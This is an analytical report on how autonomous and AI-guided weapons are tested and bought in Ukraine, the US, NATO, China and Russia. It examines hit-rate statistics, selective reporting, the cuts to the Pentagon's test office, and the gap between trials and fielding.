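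The success rate also depends on which flights are counted. Suppose units launch 100 guided drones, 40 are lost before the pilot can lock on to a target, and 45 of the other 60 hit. The success rate is 75% per lock-on but 45% per launch. It is unclear which rate the interviewees meant, and the manufacturers among them had an interest in reporting a high one.

The ministry said in September 2026 that successful strikes with AI guidance had increased tenfold since the start of the year. It did not report totals or misses, so the increase might reflect only a larger supply of modules. The size of the benefit is uncertain, but guidance very probably helps, because it removes a known cause of failure and most systems passed the range test.

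### Western weapons that did worse in Ukraine

The best-documented decline is that of Excalibur, an American GPS-guided artillery shell. It isn't an autonomous weapon, but like many drones, it uses satellite navigation. More than half of the shells hit their targets in early 2023, but fewer than 10% did some months later, according to confidential Ukrainian assessments that The Washington Post obtained in 2024. The assessments attributed the decline to Russian jamming, with the caveat that troops fired far fewer shells in the later months and did not observe where many of them landed.

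Fixes for jamming did not always last. JDAM guided bombs arrived in Ukraine in February 2023 and began missing their targets within weeks. The manufacturer supplied a more jam-resistant version in May, but Russia strengthened its jamming, and the hit rate reached its lowest point in July. A senior US defence official said that the Pentagon had expected jamming to defeat some of these weapons, and that the Pentagon and the manufacturers sometimes supplied solutions within hours or days.

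Changing how troops launch a weapon can also make earlier results misleading. Nearly 90% of GBU-39 bombs dropped from aircraft hit their targets, but Ukrainian officials said a ground-launched version was ineffective.

Skydio, an American company, designed its X2 reconnaissance drone around US military requirements from the early 2010s, when American forces faced little jamming in Iraq and Afghanistan. The drone used fixed radio frequencies, which Russian jammers could easily block. Skydio told CSIS that it had warned of this problem. Its teams visited Ukraine more than 30 times between 2022 and 2024 while developing a replacement, the X10D, which can resist jamming and navigate without GPS. A trial in the United States could have exposed the fault, but the X2 would have passed any test that followed the original requirements.

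Anduril sent about 40 Ghost reconnaissance drones to Ukraine in 2022. The company had misjudged the terrain and GPS jamming, according to DroneXL's *Anduril Altius drones crash twice* (2025), which relays reporting by Reuters. Ukraine's security service stopped using Anduril's Altius attack drones in 2024 because the drones lost their link and missed targets, according to Militarnyi's *SSU Abandons Altius Attack Drones after Failures at Front*. The Pentagon selected a version of the Altius for its Replicator program.

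Anduril acknowledges that its Altius and Ghost drones both struggled with jamming early in the war, but says the Altius has destroyed many Russian targets. Chomsky reports in *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests* that the company's engineers worked alongside Ukrainian units and redesigned the Ghost as the Ghost X, which Anduril says later met new standards in Ukraine and in US government jamming tests.

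Reported test results conflict for the HX-2, an attack drone from the German company Helsing. Helsing (2026) reported hit rates at or near 100% in military tests in Germany, the UK and Kenya. But a German defence ministry presentation stated that only 25% of the drones could launch in front-line tests by Ukraine's 14th Regiment, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by Kyiv Post. Militarnyi's *WELT* reports that a Ukrainian document recorded five hits in 14 cases and attributed the failures to unstable video, limited ability to acquire targets and awkward touch controls. Bloomberg's sources also described jamming that cut the link to operators, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukraine pauses further orders of German Helsing drones after test problems* (2026).

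Helsing said it did not know of the presentation and denied that many drones failed at take-off. It said that the front-line tests had succeeded, that Ukraine had approved the HX-2 for use, and that the unit that tested it had asked for more than 1,000 additional drones.

Later in 2026, the HX-2 hit 15 of 17 targets at an exercise in Lithuania, according to razomua.media's *Helsing HX-2 struck 15 of 17 targets in Lithuania*. If its true hit rate had been the same in both places, a gap this large in Lithuania's favour would occur less than 1% of the time, so luck is an unlikely explanation. Jamming, different operators or improvements to the drone could each explain the gap, but the published figures are not detailed enough to show how much each contributed. The Ukrainian army could partly settle this by releasing the launch records with the software version for each flight.

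Some foreign systems have done well. In 2024 the American company Shield AI tested its V-BAT reconnaissance drone against seven powerful jammers at once at a Ukrainian range. Ukrainian forces then flew it 95 kilometres into contested territory, where it found an air-defence battery and relayed its position for a rocket strike. The company's engineers were there to help, so the mission did not show how troops would manage alone. Ukraine still ordered more than 200 of the drones. RSIS (2026) describes another American design, the Hornet, as part of a successful campaign against Russian supply lines.

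### What combat records leave out

Combat tests autonomous weapons against an enemy who is trying to win, with jammers and decoys that no test team designed. But combat records are poor, and they are worse when drones use terminal guidance. This guidance matters most when jamming has cut the drone's link to its pilot, but the same jamming cuts the video, so the pilot cannot tell whether the drone hit unless another drone is watching.

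Units also have more reason to document successes than failures. They earn points only for confirmed results, and 95% of drone units have joined the scheme, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s “points-for-kills” procurement system has delivered 181,000 items to the front* (2026). A rating based only on hits would place a drone with 300 hits in 1,000 launches above one with 100 hits in 200, even though the second hits more often. The ministry's announcement does not explain whether the rating counts launches or allows for the skill of the units that use each drone.

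Survivorship bias affects the evidence about both weapons and companies. General Alexus Grynkewich, NATO's top commander in Europe, said that the few firms that had tried Ukraine had either learned a lot or gone home, according to *NATO Commander Urges More Arms Makers To Test Their Weapons in Ukraine*. A survey of the companies still there would miss the ones that left. Troops may also reject a good weapon too soon. William LaPlante, then the Pentagon's head of acquisition, said soldiers in a fight for their lives will "try it three times" and then throw it aside. A weapon that works 60% of the time has about a 6% chance of failing on all three tries.

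There is also usually no comparison group, because guided and unguided drones go to different units, on different days, against different targets. When guidance modules are scarce, commanders could choose at random which of several similar units receive them first. No unit would lose equipment it would otherwise have had, and analysts could compare hits per launch between the two groups.

None of these figures include civilian harm. A strike that hits the chosen vehicle counts as a success whether or not anyone else was nearby, and a guided drone that loses its target may hit something that nobody sees. Longer lock-on ranges also increase the risk to civilians. A drone that locks on from a kilometre away and flies at 25 metres per second takes 40 seconds to reach its target. If the link fails during that time, nobody can call off the strike when a civilian car pulls up beside the target.

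### The objection to testing in battle

Mykhailo Fedorov, now Ukraine's defence minister, called his country's approach "R&D on the battlefield" when the Test in Ukraine scheme began, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine invites foreign defense companies to test weapons on the battlefield*. The U.S. Commerce Department's *Ukraine Country Commercial Guide* calls the war "a rare chance to field-test weapons". Critics can object that people living near the front never agreed to take part in a test, and that soldiers may die relying on a prototype. Foreign companies, meanwhile, gain data and a selling point. The OECD's *Ukraine Launches Platform for Foreign AI-Enabled Weapons Testing in Active War Zone* (2025), a machine-written entry in a database of AI incidents, lists the scheme as a hazard but reports no harm.

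Ukraine responds that delays also lead to deaths. Russia attacks whether or not a drone has finished its tests, and a unit without a new drone must use an older one or send soldiers instead. If guidance really raises the hit rate from 15% to 75%, pilots need between one and two drones per hit instead of about seven, and they spend less time exposed to attack. The ministry adds that a person still decides whether to strike.

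This reply is strong when a new system replaces a worse one that troops already use. It is weaker for a foreign prototype that no Ukrainian unit has asked for, and it does not justify skipping checks that take only a few days. The seven-company test was small, and adding a civilian truck beside the target would not have made it much longer. Ukraine is a party to Additional Protocol I, so it must review the legality of new weapons under Article 36. The ministry's guidance for drone manufacturers does not mention that review, though officials may carry it out separately.

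## How the campaigns compare

Ukraine decides what to buy partly from combat records, while most of the other campaigns end in an exercise or a contest. The table compares the eight campaigns as of early December 2026. It lists what organisers have disclosed, and some probably measure more than they have disclosed.

| Campaign | Who runs it | What changes between stages | Opponent free to act? | What is measured | Who judges | What is published | Human role in using force | Route to purchase or fielding |
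|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI pilots and combat aircraft | DARPA, then the US Air Force | Simulator, converted fighter, uncrewed jet | Partly: a pilot in arranged fights | Safety limits; wins in the 2020 contest | The programme's own testers | 2020 scores; flight counts, but not who won in 2023 | A person authorises live shots | Production contracts, before the choice of software |
| AUKUS trials | Three governments | Places, tasks, number of drones | Mostly no; scientists staged attacks in 2023 | Shared control and data; retraining | Organisers | Size of events | Mostly surveillance and simulated strikes | Experimental kit for three British units |
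| NATO LCI-X | Allied Command Transformation | One cell, several cells, NATO networks | No in August 2026; crews followed flight plans | Detection speed, tracking, data accuracy | Organisers | Names of measures, no scores | NATO says people decide | Each member decides for itself |
| Naval trials | Portuguese Navy, NATO, US Navy | Engineers' tests, staff exercise, patrols | Largely yes at REPMUS 2025 | Connections; which side sees the other first | Umpires; the navies | Availability and cost in the Baltic; otherwise mostly size | Mostly surveillance; unclear for strikes | Some boats already on patrol or in combat |
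| Project Convergence | US Army | Timed relay, arranged scenes, free fight | Yes in 2026 | Network data; soldiers' opinions | Army evaluators independent of the developers | Officials' verdicts, no full report | A person approves each strike | Roll-out to all active divisions |
| DASH and Maven | US Air Force; several US headquarters | Single decisions, then linked ones | Simulated in DASH | Speed, options, usable plans | Not disclosed for the main DASH score | Selected scores | The software advises | DASH shapes requirements; Maven is in use |
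| Replicator and Drone Dominance | Pentagon | Range, darkness, price | Little; jamming apparently in separate tests | Hits, times, ability to manufacture | The office that places the orders | Rankings and quantities | A pilot selects the target | Orders by rank |
| Ukraine | Defence ministry, Brave1, combat units | Documents or range, then combat | Yes, in combat | Confirmed hits | Ministry and units | Purchases and some pass counts; few misses | A person usually selects the target | Contracts, then repeat orders by rating |

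### Pass marks, rankings and deadlines

The clearest published pass mark in the table is Ukraine's for guidance systems, which requires two hits in three attempts. A system that hits half the time has an even chance of passing. Officials could have set a much better pass mark by requiring eight hits in ten attempts. The same system would then pass about 5% of the time, while one that hits 90% of the time would pass 93% of the time. This would have required at most 49 more drones across the seven companies.

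Drone Dominance mainly ranks its entrants. A ranking helps divide an order among them, but a high rank does not show that a drone is good enough, because the best drone in a weak field still comes first.

Other gates have conditions that outsiders cannot check. The US Air Force said it awarded production contracts for its uncrewed combat aircraft early because both designs had already met rigorous mission requirements, according to D'Urso (2026) in *U.S. Air Force Awards CCA Production Contracts*. Important tests were still to come. In February the aircraft were carrying inert weapons in a phase that officials described as developmental, according to ASDNews' *CCA Program Progresses Through Deliberate Weapons Integration* (2026). On 15 July, four weeks after the contracts, a prototype fired a live missile at a computer-simulated target. A person authorised the shot, according to Primary Ignition's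 *Air Force CCA Program Gets Names, Targets 500 Aircraft by 2032* (2026). The aircraft's first large exercise, Emerald Flag, had not yet taken place by mid-September, Trevithick (2026) reported in *USAF's Fighter Drones To Make Debut In A Large Scale Exercise*. The missile shot and the exercise may change how squadrons use the aircraft, but they were too late to inform the decision to start production.

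By contrast, the US Army is working to a deadline in fielding "launched effects", small drones that troops launch from aircraft or vehicles. Pentagon leaders told it to equip the whole force by the end of 2026, according to Defense Daily's *Defense Watch*. By late November, the Army had delivered nearly 1,500 of the drones to 11 divisions and three task forces.

Williams and Lawson (2020) argue in their master's thesis, *Analyzing the Challenges and Obstacles to Developing and Fielding Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous*, that rigorous testing of autonomous systems pushes most programmes over budget and behind schedule. A fixed deadline limits these overruns and makes failure visible, as when Replicator missed its target in August 2025. But a deadline alone gives nobody a reason to stop a programme. Organisers could set both the decision date and the pass mark in advance, and let systems that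 fall short try again at the next event. Drone Dominance already holds rounds every six months, so it would only need to publish a minimum score to work this way.

### Connection, speed and wrong targets

Most performance figures that organisers release describe how many systems connected or how quickly they worked, both of which computers log automatically. Counting how often a system picks the wrong target is harder, because testers have to know what every object on the range is, include objects that the system should leave alone, and repeat the test often enough for a rare mistake to appear.

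Tests also need realistic proportions of military and civilian vehicles. Suppose software recognises 90% of military vehicles and wrongly flags 1% of civilian ones. On a range with 20 of each, it will flag 18 military vehicles and, on average, 0.2 civilian ones, so about 99% of the vehicles it flags are military. In a district with 20 military vehicles and 2,000 civilian ones, it will flag 18 military vehicles and 20 civilian ones, so more than half are civilian, even though the software's error rates haven't changed. A range test can predict the second result only if the testers report the two error rates separately and someone estimates the traffic where troops will use the system.

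DASH went further than most campaigns by scoring whether plans were usable. The target-recognition software trials in the table have produced almost no public false-alarm figures. A commander might accept a slower system that makes fewer mistakes, but cannot make that choice from speed figures alone. Publishing only speed also gives companies a reason to remove any check that takes time.

### Who judges the results

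Organisers judge most of these events, though sometimes the companies do. When American and Moroccan soldiers tested ground robots with counter-drone equipment in 2026, the developers evaluated their own systems against the Army's criteria, according to Defense Daily. Self-evaluation is a reasonable way to improve a prototype, because developers know where to look for faults. But they also choose how to count a run that went wrong for an unclear reason, so their results are a poor basis for deciding whether to buy the system.

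Choices about which runs to count can matter more than the number of runs. If a drone succeeds on 16 of 20 flights, and its maker blames three of the four failures on the operator and drops them, its success rate rises from 80% to 94%. The maker may be right about all three, but an outside evaluator would want to see the evidence and would ask whether operator error had also caused failures in rival products.

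The US Army's evaluators are independent of the companies and engineers who build its command network, but they are part of the Army, which wants the network. A Pentagon office outside the services also oversees their weapons testing.

### The cuts to the Pentagon's test office

Congress created the post of Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983, after rifles malfunctioned in Vietnam and an anti-aircraft gun failed its tests. The director reports to both the defence secretary and Congress. The services run most tests, and the director's staff review the plans and results.

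Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the Pentagon's operational test office to 30 civilians and 15 military personnel on 27 May 2025. He wrote in the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025) that an internal review had found redundant, non-essential work that the law did not require and that slowed weapons delivery. He estimated the savings at more than $300 million a year. He also ended the office's contractor support. The Institute for Defense Analyses, which managed the office's test data, received notice that all its tasks for the office were over, according to CBS News' *Layoffs loom at Pentagon-funded think tank after Hegseth slashes weapons-testing office*.

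Sources disagree about how large the office had been. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) gives 126 civilian posts, 106 of them filled. Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon's testing-oversight office* (2025) reports 94 employees, and the breakdown by section in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) adds up to 89 posts. By any of these counts, the office lost roughly two-thirds or more of its civilian posts.

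The number of programmes it oversees also fell, from 265 in 2024 to 173 in 2025. Some left the list because the Pentagon had cancelled or merged them, and others because the office decided they no longer needed oversight. The Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren objected in October 2025 that the testing office had dropped operational testing of a new assault aircraft, one of the Army's highest priorities. Even with the shorter list, the workload rose from about two programmes per civilian post to nearly six, based on the figure of 126 posts.

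GAO reported that the office's staff were covering fields outside their expertise and had lost access to test data for about two months. Breaking Defense reported that electronic warfare was one of the gaps in expertise. Jamming, a form of electronic warfare, defeated several of the Western weapons sent to Ukraine. Staff also feared that the services might avoid operational tests by using a faster purchasing route intended for rapid prototyping and fielding. In February 2026 the office was overseeing only 15 of about 110 efforts using that route, according to a letter released by the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026).

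Former officials told Defense One that the cuts might weaken the office's second opinions but might not reduce safety. GAO found that the changes had streamlined some processes but increased the risk of undiscovered faults. It did not document any weapon that had reached troops with such a fault, but this is weak reassurance because a smaller office is also less likely to notice such a case.

By January 2026 the office had recovered to 45 civilian posts, but unevenly. The section for space and strategic weapons went from 14 posts to three and back to nine, while the one for land warfare went from 19 to four and then five. By then Congress had passed a law requiring the Pentagon to request enough money for the office to do its work. Congress also asked for a report on the effects of the cuts, which the office had not delivered by May, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field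 weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). In June the office was still analysing its workload.

On 30 July the director, Amy Henninger, moved 25 years of unclassified annual reports to a site that only authorised personnel can open. The Pentagon said that adversaries could use AI to combine scattered facts into detailed profiles of American weaknesses, according to *Pentagon removes decades of weapon test reports from public view* (2026), a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times. The danger is plausible, but the restriction protects little unless it also covers future reports, because adversaries had years to copy the old ones and the watchdog group POGO has put an archive of them online. Critics say the law requires the office to publish future reports.

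Senator Warren and Representative Donald Norcross demanded in August that Hegseth reverse the cuts and restore the reports. Each is the senior Democrat on an armed services subcommittee, according to Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, and their senior subcommittee members are in line to become chairs, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). As chairs, Warren and Norcross would find it easier to call hearings on the subject.

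### From a good trial to a funded programme

Defence officials call the gap between a prototype and a funded programme the "valley of death". Miller (2025), an engineer at the research organisation MITRE, argues in *Then What?* that the phrase is misleading because there are many obstacles, and clearing one does not help with the next. One example is an experimental rifle scope for US Marines. It addressed real problems in combat, but it needed batteries, and riflemen could not reasonably carry spares just to use their rifles. A trial of how well the scope worked would not have revealed this problem.

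Better trials alone may do little to get a new drone fielded. Suppose the drone must perform well in its trial, win a place in the budget, work with existing equipment, fit into training and have a supply of spare parts. If it has an 80% chance of meeting each requirement, independently of the others, its chance of meeting all five is 33%. If perfect preparation made success in the trial certain, that chance would rise only to 41%.

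Funding is often the slowest step. The American services draft their budgets more than a year before the money arrives, so a good result in September can come too late for the next budget. Congress also tends to begin the fiscal year with stopgap funding, which normally prevents new programmes from starting. The stopgap in force in early December 2026 was due to expire on the 11th, and Defense Daily expected another. The Atlantic Council argues that NATO has a similar difficulty, because its members still need to align their procurement rules before they can buy a tested technology in quantity.

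Evidence on how often trials lead to use is patchy. Drone Dominance chose 44% of the companies in its first round and 18% in its second. Those rates are high for military trials, but the Pentagon had already set aside the money. The Defense Innovation Unit, which adapts commercial technology for the armed forces, has reported that about half of the prototypes it completed by 2023 led to production contracts. Its projects usually start with existing products, so the rate for experimental autonomy is probably lower.

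Miller cites a 2018 study of 17 military technologies that changed how wars are fought. All 17 needed accompanying changes in areas such as training, organisation and doctrine. The study looked only at successes, so it cannot show how many technologies failed despite similar changes. It suggests that a campaign should test those changes along with the equipment, as the Air Force's experimental unit in Nevada is doing with uncrewed aircraft. The Pentagon may create a larger organisation of this kind. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that officials have set deadlines for work on a command that Hegseth proposed two months earlier.

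A purchase does not guarantee use either. The US Army bought nearly 10,000 augmented-reality headsets in two early versions that did not meet soldiers' needs. According to GAO, they will go into storage, though some may be used for tests. A separate GAO review in 2026 found that some programmes had entered a rapid purchasing route before their technology was ready, which delayed delivery.

### What outsiders can see

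Most results from the eight campaigns are secret, and press offices or companies released much of the rest. Selective release leaves out detail and can also make trials look more successful than they were. Suppose half of all trials succeed, and organisers announce 90% of the successes and 20% of the failures. Someone who reads every announcement will see a success rate of 82%.

Leaked accounts, by contrast, are skewed toward failures. The memo on the Army's "very high risk" network and the accounts of colliding drone boats became public because somebody thought they were alarming, and people have little reason to leak a memo about a routine success. Official and leaked accounts together therefore show what can go right and wrong better than they show how often either happens.

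Audits and test reports are the best correction, because auditors and testers decide what to examine before they know the result. Besides withdrawing its own test reports, the Pentagon in 2026 blocked the public release of GAO's yearly report on the F-35 fighter for the first time in more than 20 years, The Straits Times reported. These steps don't prove that the results were bad, but they make it harder for anyone outside government to tell.

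### China and Russia

The same caution applies more strongly to China and Russia, where the state controls most military news. Both clearly test in stages, but too little information is public to show whether a particular weapon must pass one stage before moving to the next.

Russia has long used wars as part of its testing. It sent the Uran-9, an armed robotic ground vehicle, to Syria, and in 2018 a researcher from a defence ministry institute described the results at a conference in St Petersburg. Operators had lost control of the vehicle 17 times for up to a minute and twice for up to an hour and a half. They could control it from only 300 to 500 metres away, instead of the several kilometres intended. The AUKUS governments have not released this much detail about failures in any of their trials. Russia accepted the vehicle for service in 2019 and used it in a large exercise in 2021, but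 it is unclear how fully engineers had corrected the faults. During the war in Ukraine, Russia also set up Rubicon, a centre that develops drone tactics, trains crews and fights at the front, which should let lessons from combat reach developers quickly.

China has had less recent combat to learn from and relies more on contests, simulators and exercises. Its army has held competitions for ground robots since 2014. In 2021 the official military newspaper reported that fighter pilots were training against an AI opponent in a simulator, and that the AI had beaten an experienced pilot. Two years later, Chinese aircraft designers described a real flight in which a small drone under AI control defeated one flown by a person on the ground. This resembles the small-aircraft stage that DARPA planned for its programme and then skipped. At Zhurihe in Inner Mongolia, Chinese units also fight a standing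 opposing force that beat the visiting brigades in six of seven battles in 2014. Those battles show that the army has a place to test autonomous weapons and is willing to let visiting units lose, though the battles themselves did not test such weapons.

Chinese accounts of AI in combat training mostly report successes. A controlled press would report successes whether the tests were going well or badly, so the lack of reported failures is not evidence either that the systems work or that nobody is testing them hard.
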